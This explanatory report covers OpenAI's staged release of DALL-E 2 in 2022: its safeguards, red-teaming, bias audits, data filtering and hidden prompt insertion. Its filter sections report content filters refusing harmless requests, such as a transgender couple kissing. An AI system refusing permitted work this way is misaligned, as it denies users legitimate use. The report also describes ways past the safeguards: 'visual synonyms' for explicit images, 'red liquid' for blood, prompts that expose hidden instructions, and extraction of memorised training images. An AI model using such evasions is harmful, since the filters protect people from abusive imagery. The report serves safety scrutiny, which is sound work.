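# OpenAI's staged release of DALL-E 2 and the safety debate around it, April to September 2022

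## What DALL-E 2 was and how OpenAI widened access to it

DALL-E 2 was a text-to-image model, an AI system that generates images from written descriptions. OpenAI, a San Francisco AI company with close ties to Microsoft, announced it on 6 April 2022. A user typed a description, called a prompt, and got several images within seconds. The user could also mark part of a picture and describe a change to it, or ask for variations on an existing image. "DALL-E" combines the names of the painter Salvador Dalí and the Pixar film WALL-E.

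OpenAI chose a staged release for DALL-E 2, opening it to larger and larger groups and adjusting its safeguards between stages. A few hundred people had access in April, and by 28 September anyone could sign up.

The first DALL-E, which OpenAI showed in January 2021, made cartoonish pictures, often on a plain background (Kahn, *Move over, Photoshop*, 2022). DALL-E 2 made images that could pass for photographs, at four times the resolution. OpenAI's web page for the system, *DALL·E 2*, reports that evaluators who compared the two models preferred the newer one 71.7% of the time for how well the image matched its caption and 88.8% of the time for photorealism. The photorealism result bears more on safety, because a fake photograph can deceive people only if it looks like a photograph.

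### From prompt to image

Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, set out the design. It builds on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that represents images and captions in one shared space, so that matching pairs lie close together. Each representation, or embedding, is a list of numbers. DALL-E 2 goes from caption to picture by way of such a list. Given a caption *y*, a component called the prior produces an image embedding *z*, roughly the list that CLIP would compute for a picture fitting the caption. A decoder then produces the picture *x* from the embedding. In probabilities:

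$$P(x \mid y) = P(x \mid z, y)\,P(z \mid y)$$

The prior supplies the last factor, and the decoder supplies the one before it. In the version that worked best, both are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from training examples and make something new by starting from noise and removing it step by step. In training, the prior receives a caption and a noisy image embedding and learns to predict the clean one. In use, it generates two candidate embeddings and keeps the one closer to the caption's embedding. The decoder turns noise into a 64-by-64-pixel image, and two more diffusion models enlarge it to 256 by 256 and then to 1,024 by 1,024.

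Using CLIP embeddings makes the images more varied, because the embedding fixes only the subject and style, and the decoder can fill in the remaining detail differently each time. Ramesh and colleagues asked people to compare the design with GLIDE, OpenAI's text-to-image model of December 2021. People judged the new model's images more diverse in 70.5% of comparisons, but rated GLIDE slightly better at matching the caption and about equal on photorealism. CLIP embeddings also link attributes to objects poorly, so a request for a red cube on top of a blue cube often produced an image with the colours swapped, and lettering came out garbled. Ramesh and colleagues wrote that better images leave fewer signs of their origin, and that anyone assessing the risk has to consider who will have access.

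### Two earlier releases

OpenAI had limited access to its models before. In 2019 it published its text generator GPT-2 in steps, the smallest version first and the full model nine months later, because it feared misuse. In 2020 it instead kept GPT-3, a much larger successor, on its own servers and let selected developers and companies use it through a programming interface, with commercial use allowed from the start.

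That meant scholars were still probing GPT-3 for bias while businesses built on it. When a reporter raised this with Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team in 2021, she replied, "maybe that should change for future models," according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI again kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, but this time it allowed only non-commercial use at first.

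### The research preview, April to July

OpenAI called the first stage a research preview and capped it at 400 people. *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public*, in Analytics India Magazine, lists 200 employees, 165 "company friends" (board members, some Microsoft staff, and friends and family of employees), ten creatives and a few researchers, about 25 if the total was 400. OpenAI set the cap so that there would be few enough images for humans to review. Vox reported that limiting the launch to trusted users had also been one of the main suggestions of the outside researchers who tested the system beforehand.

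OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the post that closed the staged release in September, gives a different number, saying the preview opened to "200 artists, researchers, and trusted users". The two figures are consistent if the later one leaves out staff, since the earlier count of 400 included 200 employees. So 400 is the better figure for everyone with access. On either count, only about 35 people came in as artists or researchers, and most of the "trusted users" had a personal or business tie to the company.

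These first users could make images only for non-commercial purposes. Each image had a row of coloured squares in its bottom right corner as a signature. Creative Bloq called this a "telltale" watermark, though anyone could crop it off. OpenAI also asked users to flag outputs that seemed harmful and not to share photorealistic images that included faces, though users could still make and view such images.

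On 18 May OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from its waitlist. Joanne Jang, the product manager for DALL-E, announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) that users had by then made over 3 million images. She wrote that OpenAI hoped to admit people faster as it learned more and gained confidence in its safety system. She did not define that confidence by an error rate or any other measure that an outsider could check.

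OpenAI next loosened its rule on faces. On 21 June a tester posted that OpenAI now allowed users to share images with realistic faces. *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (The Decoder, 2022) reported that OpenAI justified the change by saying it could now block attempts to depict public figures and that the faces in the images did not belong to real people. The Decoder also wrote that OpenAI had previously blocked the generation of faces, which overstates the earlier rule. It pointed out that a photorealistic picture of invented children in a war zone could mislead many people without showing a famous face. OpenAI's rules probably prohibited such a picture as deception, but a filter for celebrities would not stop it.

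### The beta, July to September

On 20 July OpenAI started the paid beta and began inviting a million people from the waitlist over the following weeks. At the rate announced in May, about 9,000 people would have joined by that date, so the beta would increase access roughly a hundredfold. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that "people are going to find ways around the rules" (*Surreal or too real?*, Michigan Public, 2022). Jang told the same reporter that there were still "a lot of unknown unknowns".

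Under the pricing in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), each user got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 in every later month, and could buy 115 more for $15. One credit covered either one prompt, which returned four images, or one edit or set of variations, which returned three. A paid pack was therefore enough for about 460 images, at 3.3 cents each. Michigan Public reported the free allowance as 50 images, but 50 credits made about 200. Its figure of 50 images a day for the research preview is probably too low for the same reason, since 400 people at that rate could have made only about 840,000 images by 18 May, well short of the 3 million made by then.

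The beta also ended the ban on commercial use, so users could now sell, reprint and merchandise their images, including those they had made during the preview. They had told OpenAI they planned to use them for children's books, game characters and film storyboards. Kahn had noted in April that OpenAI's language research often reached commercial products within about 18 months, and DALL-E 2 did so in fifteen weeks.

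The beta restricted faces more strictly in uploaded images than in generated ones. OpenAI rejected uploaded photographs that contained realistic faces, and it rejected attempts to create the likeness of a public figure. It also changed how the system handled prompts that described people without stating their race or gender.

In August OpenAI added outpainting, which extends an image beyond its original borders in the same style, letting users build large pictures of any shape. By then more than a million people were using DALL-E 2, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E introducing outpainting*, and new users still had to join the waitlist.

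OpenAI lifted its ban on uploading faces in September 2022. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) reported the change on 20 September and reproduced a post from 19 September in which a user showed variations on his own photograph, so the feature was live by then. OpenAI had allowed face uploads earlier but withdrew the feature for safety reasons, according to The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces*. In its letter to customers, OpenAI cited people who wanted to try out hairstyles on themselves, film-makers editing scenes, and a reconstructive surgeon who used the system to show patients likely results. It said stronger filters and new ways of detecting misuse had made the change possible. Users still needed the consent of anyone in a photograph they uploaded. PetaPixel could not see how OpenAI would enforce that, and it is hard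 to see how a filter could, because a photograph does not show whether its subject agreed.

OpenAI removed the waitlist on 28 September (SiliconANGLE, 2022). More than 1.5 million people were then making over 2 million images a day, up from an average of about 70,000 a day in the first six weeks of the preview. OpenAI still called the system a beta and did not change its prices. On 3 November it let developers build the model into their own products. By then DALL-E 2 had more than 3 million users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

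These dates differ from those on OpenAI's website. The timeline at the end of the September post now puts the research preview in March, the weekly admissions in April, the beta in June and outpainting in July, each a month too early. In the copy of the post archived on gwern.net, OpenAI (2022) gives April, May, July and August. The archived months are correct, since they agree with Kahn's launch-day article and with OpenAI's own dated announcements of 18 May and 20 July, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI removes DALL-E beta waitlist, tests API* also places outpainting in August.

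### How OpenAI enforced its content policy

OpenAI's content policy prohibited users from creating, uploading or sharing violent, adult, hateful or political images. The ban on political images even covered pictures of ballot boxes and protests. Before the model generated anything, one filter checked the text of the prompt and another checked any uploaded image. If either found a likely violation, the system returned no picture and warned the user that repeated attempts could lead to suspension.

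Word filters are easy to get around. NPR's reporter found that the system refused requests for blood but would draw a man with "red liquid" on his face. Filters can also block harmless requests. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Begins Allowing Users To Edit Faces With DALL-E 2*, mentioned customers who found the filters overzealous and inaccurate, and OpenAI told customers in September that it had been working to reduce false flags.

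OpenAI backed up the filters with monitoring. Automated checks flagged suspect activity, human reviewers examined it, and users could lose their accounts for confirmed violations. Monitoring mattered because the filters checked the wording of a request, while the harm might come from the image or from what the user did with it.

### What the May figures count

Jang reported in the May update that OpenAI had flagged as possible violations less than 0.05% of the images users had downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, and OpenAI deactivated accounts over the confirmed cases. These figures imply fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images.

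That percentage covers only images that users downloaded or shared. The Decoder applied it to every image to get "about 450 images out of three million", so 450 is a rough upper limit. Jang did not say how many images were downloaded or shared, but each prompt returned several, so users probably did neither with most of them. If they kept one in ten, there would be fewer than 45 confirmed violations.

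A low count is also a poor guide to how many violations there were, because it includes only those that OpenAI caught. If its checks found half of all violations among the downloaded and shared images, the true rate was twice the confirmed one. To estimate how many it missed, OpenAI would need people to review a random sample of images that nothing had flagged. It had kept the April group small so that humans could review the group's output, but Jang reported no result of this kind. The figures also exclude prompts that the filters refused, so they do not show how often people tried to break the rules.

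The May users were also an unusual group. Many were OpenAI staff and their friends, and all of them risked losing an account that many others were waiting for. If their flag and violation rates had held in September and users had saved every image, 2 million images a day would have produced up to 1,000 flags for human reviewers and up to 300 confirmed violations daily. But there was little reason to expect those rates to hold once anyone could sign up.

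## What the outside testers found and what OpenAI disclosed

In February 2022, about two months before the launch, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to form a red team, a group that looks for a system's harms and weaknesses before wider release. Lama Ahmad, a policy researcher at the company, said in *'The Cat Is Out of the Bag'*, a KQED radio interview published that September, that OpenAI had worked with people from universities and civil society organisations. The subjects she listed included disinformation, bias, violent content and harmful imagery involving children.

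OpenAI had made preliminary risk assessments of GPT-3 and of Codex, its model for writing computer code, but it first used outside red teams for DALL-E 2, according to Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. They explain that testing a model without safeguards shows how risky the model itself is, while testing it with safeguards shows where the safeguards fail.

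The DALL-E 2 testers found at least one way to get sexually explicit images past the defences. They used "visual synonyms", descriptions of permitted things that look like prohibited ones. This led OpenAI to strengthen the defences before launch, but Ahmad and colleagues give no success rate for the trick before or after the fix, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much safer the system became.

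The testers did not get the training data, so they could show that the model drew nurses as women but could not check whether the training photographs showed mostly female nurses or OpenAI's own processing had skewed the mix. Academic researchers also complained to Michigan Public that a secret dataset left outsiders unable to assess what caused the stereotypes. The origin of the images was unclear too. Michigan Public reported that OpenAI had licensed more than 650 million of them, while Vox described images scraped off the internet.

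### The risks OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI published a Risks and Limitations document, also called a system card, and linked to it from the bottom of the DALL-E 2 web page. It covered explicit content, stereotypes, harassment, disinformation and the effect the preview might have on other developers.

OpenAI tried to limit explicit content, which could disproportionately harm women, by removing sexual images from the training data. It disclosed that the model then generated fewer images of women in general. OpenAI also filtered prompts and uploads, but users could get around these filters with visual synonyms.

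OpenAI wrote that the system "inherits various biases from its training data". In *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist*, a forum user named Paul reposted part of a Vice article that quotes OpenAI's document at more length. OpenAI said the model could harm people by reinforcing stereotypes about them, erasing or denigrating them, working less well for them, or subjecting them to indignity. These harms need different tests, because counting the women in pictures of lawyers can reveal a stereotype but cannot show whether the system refuses some groups' ordinary requests more often.

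The main examples of harassment and disinformation were deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) and doctored pictures of news events. OpenAI also warned, in a passage that the AI Incident Database quotes, that the technology "could affect how people perceive the authenticity of content more generally". OpenAI relied on the coloured squares in the corner of each image and on a rule that users disclose that AI had made it. Hyperallergic's *“DALL-E,” the New AI Artist Who Can Draw Anything* doubted that OpenAI could enforce either measure if it opened the system to the whole internet.

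OpenAI had its weakest answer to the risk that the preview would encourage competitors. It wrote that even a harmless preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies and tactics". Filters, watermarks and a cap on users don't reduce this risk, because a competitor only has to see that the method works. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, who criticised the release later in 2022, argued that OpenAI had barely discussed copycats, and cited only a remark that DALL-E 2 might accelerate both good and bad uses of image generation. They were right that OpenAI had no safeguard against copying, and they pointed out that the research paper gave others many details of the method. But they overstated their case when they wrote at one point that OpenAI had not mentioned copying at all, since the sentence about investment describes how copying would start.

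OpenAI also wrote that keeping the preview small had drawbacks, because restricted access could favour certain groups and gave OpenAI control over how people used the images. It still judged limited access "overall right" as a starting point, Analytics India Magazine reported, and promised to support outside research through a programme giving researchers access to the underlying model.

### What the bias tests could show

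In OpenAI's own examples, the prompts "CEO" and "builder" produced almost only white men, and "flight attendant" produced women, WIRED reported in *DALL-E 2 Creates Incredible Images—and Biased Ones You Don't See* (2022). "Lawyer" produced mostly white men and "nurse" only women. Hyperallergic credited the "CEO" result to a Vice reporter, but Vice had taken it from the material OpenAI published with the preview.

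One member of the red team told WIRED that eight images generated from prompts describing subjects such as an angry man or a man in a prison cell all showed men of colour. Another tester, Maarten Sap, who studies stereotypes in AI models, had noticed that non-white people often appeared when a prompt described someone negatively.

Eight images can show more than one might expect. If the model's true share of men of colour for these prompts is *p*, and each image is an independent draw, the chance of getting eight out of eight is

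$$P(8 \text{ of } 8) = p^8$$

If men of colour made up half of the people the model drew for such prompts, the chance that all eight images would show them is 1 in 256. The chance stays below 5% for any share under about 69%. So if the eight images were a fair sample, the true share was probably more than two-thirds.

The testers' examples may not have been a fair sample, because red-team members look for bad results and naturally report the striking ones. If each image had a one-in-two chance of showing a man of colour, a tester who generated 20 sets of eight images would have about a 7.5% chance of seeing at least one set made up entirely of men of colour. But chance is a less likely explanation for the images of prisoners, given that the same model drew almost nobody but white men for "CEO" and "builder".

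A sample this small still cannot give a reliable rate, or show whether a later version had improved by a modest amount.

Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told Vox that the field also had no standard metrics for bias, which left researchers without an agreed way to measure improvement. Later studies used far more images and found the same general pattern. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) cites an analysis of over 15,000 DALL-E 2 pictures that found women were underrepresented in male-dominated jobs. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) reports that Black people appeared in only 2% of the model's occupational portraits.

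The filters could also be unfair. Hannah Rose Kirk, a member of the red team, found that one of them blocked "a transgender couple kissing on the beach". In a demonstration for The New York Times' *Meet DALL-E, the A.I. That Draws Anything at Your Command* (2022), the system also blocked "a pig with the head of a sheep", and OpenAI thought that "pig" and "head" together had probably triggered its anti-bullying filter. Both requests were harmless, but Kirk's example is more serious because such mistakes fall on one group of people. One refusal shows that the error exists, but to learn whether the filter treated transgender people worse in general, a tester would have to submit many pairs of prompts that differed only in how they described the couple and compare the refusal rates.

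### Which advice OpenAI followed

OpenAI took the red team's advice to start with trusted users. This required little change, since its deployment strategy already called for starting with a small group.

Several testers recommended releasing DALL-E 2 without any ability to generate faces, according to WIRED. The magazine spoke to about half of the 23 testers, so it is unclear whether most of them agreed. Sap thought the team had found enough risks that perhaps the model should not generate people, or anything photorealistic. Another tester, who asked WIRED for anonymity, found OpenAI's ethics staff responsive but opposed a release with faces, and did not see enough benefit to justify the possible harm.

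OpenAI instead restricted only the sharing of photorealistic faces. Unlike making the model unable to draw faces, this rule limited only people who obeyed it or feared losing their accounts, so it did less to stop malicious users. It probably had some effect among 400 users, many of whom OpenAI knew personally. Jang defended it in May as a way to reduce harm, but OpenAI dropped it in June.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told WIRED that the company wanted to learn how to generate faces safely. Miles Brundage, its head of policy research, told Vox that developers cannot foresee every problem, so they learn more by letting a limited group use the model. Vox objected that researchers already knew about many of the problems. Both points have some merit. In *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, published in July, OpenAI credited early users with flagging biased images that helped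 it design and evaluate a fix. But the company knew about the stereotypes before launch and could have asked a larger red team for more examples.

Marcelo Rinesi, of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, suspected that the exercise served to protect OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI's later account gives this some support, since Ahmad and colleagues list greater public trust among the benefits of red teaming. They also acknowledge that testers and companies may disagree about what is acceptable, and in 2022 OpenAI alone settled such disagreements. Still, the fix for visual synonyms did improve safety. The testers influenced the safeguards, but they had much less influence over whether OpenAI would release a system with one of its most useful and risky features.

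### The argument over deepfakes and disinformation

Outside the red team, much of the public argument was about fake photographs. Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told The New York Times that disinformation already existed online and the worry was that it would grow "to new levels". Mira Murati, OpenAI's head of research, answered such concerns by saying that DALL-E 2 was "not a product" and that the preview would help OpenAI build in safeguards. By July, as a million people were about to get access, Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics expert, was warning of "disinformation on steroids".

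Casper and colleagues argued that older ways of faking photographs, such as Photoshop, took time, skill or many pictures of the victim, while a text-to-image model could produce a realistic picture from an open-ended request in seconds. They compared Photoshop to a musket and Stable Diffusion, an openly available rival to DALL-E 2, to an assault rifle. Farid (2022), in *Text-to-image AI*, illustrated the change with two invented faces, one made by an older generator that mimicked real faces and the other made by DALL-E from a short description of a 50-year-old man with black hair.

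Ahmad described the same change as a benefit. She told KQED that not everyone can use Photoshop, herself included, so DALL-E would open image-making to more people. But a system that removes the need for skill also helps forgers, so OpenAI had to rely on its safeguards to separate them from other users. Ahmad's main example of a safeguard was the ban on uploading pictures of people, which OpenAI had already lifted by the time KQED published the interview on 26 September.

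Making fakes easier to produce matters most where the effort had been holding forgers back. A political forger needs a large audience to see the picture and believe it, and a faster image generator doesn't help with either. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate or former partner needs only one convincing picture and a few viewers, so the effort of making it is a bigger obstacle. The Photoshop reply is therefore weaker for sexual abuse than for election propaganda. Casper and colleagues also thought policymakers paid too much attention to misinformation, and cited an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, almost all of them featuring women.

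Farid also worried about the "liar's dividend," a liar's ability to dismiss a genuine image or recording once people know that any image or recording can be faked. He gave the example of Donald Trump, who claimed that the "Access Hollywood" recording of his remarks about women was fake after deepfakes had become widely known. No filter on DALL-E 2 could prevent this, because the liar only needs people to have heard that convincing fakes exist.

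In the first months, there was clearer evidence for the warnings about sexual images than for those about DALL-E 2 itself. Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case in which anyone had used DALL-E 2 to make particularly offensive content, and they had seen Reddit users complain of failed attempts and bans. This suggests that the safeguards made abuse harder, though the evidence is weak because people who succeed may keep quiet. People were already using Stable Diffusion to make realistic pornography, and Reddit had banned several forums devoted to AI-generated pornography under its rules against non-consensual intimate images. Farid told KQED that his laboratory got Stable Diffusion running in about an hour, without any of OpenAI's restrictions.

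He therefore put more hope in measures that do not depend on a single image generator's developer. He favoured the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity's standard, under which a camera records when, where and by whom a picture was taken, so that viewers can check that it is genuine. He had less faith in California's two deepfake laws, which covered pornography and political candidates. He argued that victims would have to prove intent to harm and that the state could do little about a forger abroad.

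## How OpenAI changed the training data and the prompts

OpenAI's prompt filters and account bans limited what users could do with DALL-E 2. The company also tried to limit what the model could draw by changing the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train it. In a June 2022 post, OpenAI described three of these pre-training mitigations: removing violent and sexual images, giving more weight to some of the remaining images, and deleting near-duplicates. It tested them on GLIDE, DALL-E 2's predecessor, or on unnamed models, and did not say that any test used the released system.

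### Filtering out violent and sexual images

People could not review hundreds of millions of images, so OpenAI trained classifiers, programs that sort images into categories. For each category, staff wrote a definition and collected a few hundred matching and non-matching examples. They then improved the classifiers through active learning, which uses a classifier's results to choose the images that people label next.

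OpenAI first worked on reducing the classifier's false alarms. It set the classifier to flag almost anything that might be violent or sexual, and people labelled what it flagged. Most of those images were harmless, so the labellers saw little disturbing material while the classifier learned not to flag similar ones. This could not uncover harmful images that the classifier had missed, so OpenAI also trained hundreds of versions of it, holding back a different part of the labelled examples each time, and noted which harmful examples these versions tended to miss. It then searched the unlabelled data for similar images and had people label them too.

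When OpenAI ran the finished classifiers on the whole dataset, it chose to risk losing good images rather than keep bad ones. It could teach a model more later but could hardly make it forget what it had learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate the content policy.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. The model trained on the filtered dataset generally produced less explicit and graphic content when prompted for it, but OpenAI gave no figures.

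### Correcting the bias that the filters caused

The filters had the side effect of skewing some results further towards men. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered GLIDE model produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered model produced almost only images of men. OpenAI suggested that the original dataset might show women more often in sexualised images, and that the classifiers might themselves be biased. To measure the effect, it compared word counts in the captions before and after filtering, and found that the frequency of "woman" had fallen by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%.

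These losses are small compared with the change in the CEO pictures. If 30% of the CEOs in the original images were women, and the filters removed women and men at those two rates, about 28% of the CEOs left would be women. So the filters may have removed professional women at a much higher rate than the overall count suggests, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance. OpenAI did not say how many pictures it generated, so it may also have looked at too few to judge.

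OpenAI corrected the imbalance by making some of the images left after filtering count more in training. It illustrated the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining images show cats. Counting each dog image twice restores the balance.

For the real data, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, with equal odds at the start. The weight of an image *x* was

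$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the image's weight is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. Images of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data, so each one left after filtering counts four times. In the cat and dog example, the formula gives dogs a weight of 1.5 and cats 0.75, so each dog again counts twice as much as each cat.

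OpenAI kept this classifier simple because a very powerful one could learn exactly which images the filters removed. It would then give every remaining image the same weight, so the weighting would have no effect. A simpler classifier recognises only broad kinds of image that the filters have made rarer, such as pictures of women.

OpenAI then trained the filtered GLIDE model further with these weights. The model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples where OpenAI had found bias. In the weighted captions, the changes in how often "man" and "woman" appeared shrank to about 1%, one an increase and the other a decrease.

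Reweighting could only undo the bias the filters had added, and the unfiltered GLIDE model already drew more male than female CEOs. The post describes reweighting as part of DALL-E 2's training, yet the examples OpenAI published in April still showed almost only white men for "CEO".

### Removing near-duplicates

The third change dealt with regurgitation, in which a model reproduces its training images. OpenAI had seen internal predecessors of DALL-E 2 do this, and worried about originality, privacy and copyright. It took 50,000 captions from the training data, used a trained model to generate an image for each, and ranked the generated images by similarity to the corresponding training images. Staff then inspected the closest matches and found a few hundred true copies, a rate below 1%.

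Almost all of the copies were simple graphics, and all of them had near-duplicates in the training data. For example, a drawing of a clock showing one o'clock might appear again showing two o'clock and three o'clock. OpenAI decided to keep one image from each group of near-duplicates.

Comparing every image with every other to find duplicates would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so OpenAI sorted the images into clusters of similar ones and compared only images in the same cluster. In a trial on a small part of the data, sorting once into 1,024 clusters found 85% of the duplicate pairs. This missed pairs that landed in different clusters, so OpenAI sorted the data five times with different cluster boundaries and found 97%.

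If the five searches had missed pairs independently of one another, they would have found

$$1 - 0.15^5 \approx 99.99\%$$

The actual figure was lower because the searches often missed the same pairs. Some near-duplicate images differ enough to fall into separate clusters almost every time, so a sixth or seventh search would probably have found few more pairs.

Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset, including images that differed from each other in meaningful ways, such as the time on a clock, and OpenAI feared that this would make the model worse. It trained two models with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the deduplicated data, and people slightly preferred the images from the second. OpenAI then repeated the test with the 50,000 captions on a model trained on deduplicated data. It compared each generated image with the whole training set, to catch copies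 of images that belonged to other captions, and found no regurgitation.

### What zero copies in 50,000 prompts proves

This result rules out frequent copying. If each prompt had a chance *p* of producing a copy, the chance of seeing none in 50,000 would be $(1-p)^{50{,}000}$, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.006%. Copies could still have made up as many as one in 17,000 images, or about 120 of the 2 million that users were making each day in September. The true number was probably lower, because users' prompts are less likely than training captions to produce a copy.

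But a random sample is a poor way to find the few images that a model has memorised. If a model had memorised 1,000 images out of 500 million, a random sample of 50,000 captions would have only about a 10% chance of including the caption of a memorised image. OpenAI also generated just one image for each caption, and a model does not reproduce a memorised image every time.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion reproduced images from its training data. The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, where copies were most likely, and generated 500 images for each. When at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected a memorised image and compared it with the original. They found 109 near-copies, most of them photographs of recognisable people.

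Nasr and colleagues' results for Imagen, a Google model, are more worrying for OpenAI's method. They tried to extract the 500 training images that were least like any others, and succeeded with three. Each of the three appeared only once in the data, so deduplication could not have prevented the copying. They also removed near-duplicates from CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny pictures, and trained a new model on the rest. It reproduced 986 training images, down from 1,280 before deduplication. They still recommended deduplication, which they expected to work better on large datasets.

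Some copies are also hard to recognise. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) reports that models can produce "template copies", which reproduce most of a photograph but change one part, such as the colour of a carpet in a furniture advertisement. Webster lists 71 exact copies and 45 template copies from the first version of Stable Diffusion, and 4 exact copies and 21 template copies from the second, whose developers had deduplicated the data. Deduplication removed a smaller share of the template copies because the advertisements differ too much to count as duplicates.

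OpenAI's method may have handled templates better, since it treated the clocks as duplicates. OpenAI did not say whether its final check could catch a copied background behind a new object.

Template copying can happen by accident. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) tried 108 everyday phrases for products, and 43 produced at least one copied template. The phrase "blue Unisex T-Shirt" made the first version of Stable Diffusion draw a real person's face. Online shops often put many designs on one photograph of a person, so the face recurs in images that a search for duplicates may treat as different. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) audited a model using prompts known to trigger memorised pictures, and only 2.1% of the generated images were pixel-level copies. Most of the memorisation was in the layout.

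Outsiders could not repeat these checks on DALL-E 2 without its training images.

### The hidden words in users' prompts

On 18 July 2022, two days before the paid beta opened, OpenAI announced a new technique to make pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". OpenAI applied it "at the system level" when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without giving a race or gender. The company did not explain the technique further.

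OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. It did not say how many users it asked, which prompts they saw, or what share said so before and after. The share before the change could have been at most about 8%, since 12 times any higher figure would exceed 100%, but the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The result also measures whether users noticed diversity, not whether the images matched the world's population.

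Users worked out the method within hours by giving the system unfinished sentences. If OpenAI was adding words to the end of a prompt, a request for a sign that didn't specify the text should make those words appear on the sign. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) reports that Andy Baio tried the prompt "a sign that spells" on the day of the announcement and got people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". That prompt doesn't mention a person, so if the paper quotes it in full, OpenAI was also adding words to prompts outside the category it had announced.

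Richard Zhang of Adobe Research gave DALL-E 2 the prompt "a person holding a sign that says" and got an image of a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). A similar prompt for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that such images rarely contain coherent text unless the prompt includes that text.

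OpenAI then confirmed the method, known as prompt insertion. A spokesperson told New Scientist that when a prompt did not specify a person's race and gender, the system added them "with weights based on the world's population". OpenAI refused to give the magazine access for its own tests.

Critics objected to the secrecy and the method. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute said that without openness the public could not judge how biased such models were. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change "a sticking plaster" that made the system seem less biased. Offert and Phan argued that OpenAI had altered users' prompts instead of fixing the model, and they thought it had acted mainly to protect a product it was about to sell.

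The case for adding words to prompts as a quick fix is still fairly strong. OpenAI was about to invite a million people to use DALL-E 2, and it had said in June that removing the bias of the original data was a difficult problem it was still studying. The added words took effect at once, and OpenAI could revise them without retraining the model. People looking at pictures of doctors see the same variety whether it comes from the model or from an added word.

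OpenAI's secrecy about this is harder to defend. Users could not tell why their pictures differed from what they had typed, and they could not switch off the extra words. Researchers could not tell whether they were measuring the model or OpenAI's additions to their prompts.

### What independent audits found

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, examined DALL-E after the change. They found that pictures of occupations now showed a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features, but other stereotypes remained. An African man stood next to a more worn-down house than an American man did, and the prompt "a happy couple" produced a man and a woman. When they asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, she appeared to be listening to someone else, but this did not happen when they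 replaced "disabled" with "blonde". Prompt insertion could not fix these pictures, because it added only race and gender. This part of the study relies on selected examples, and the study's counts come from Stable Diffusion.

A larger audit, *Stable Bias*, had a less favourable result for occupations. In early 2023, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues compared DALL-E 2 with two versions of Stable Diffusion, using the prompt "Photo portrait of a" followed by each of 146 occupations. Because they did not want to assign a gender to people who do not exist, they generated 2,040 reference images from prompts that named genders and ethnic groups, and had software sort these into 24 clusters by appearance. They then counted how many occupational portraits resembled the clusters made up mostly of images from prompts with the word "woman".

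| Occupations, by women's share of US workers | Women among US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

DALL-E 2 had the lowest share in every group. The clusters may miss some women, but a separate check using software-written captions of the portraits found a similar pattern. Of the captions that mentioned a gender, only 20% mentioned a woman for DALL-E 2, compared with 38% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the occupations with the most Black workers, 22.1% of the US workforce is Black, but 4.5% of DALL-E 2's images fell into clusters associated with Black people.

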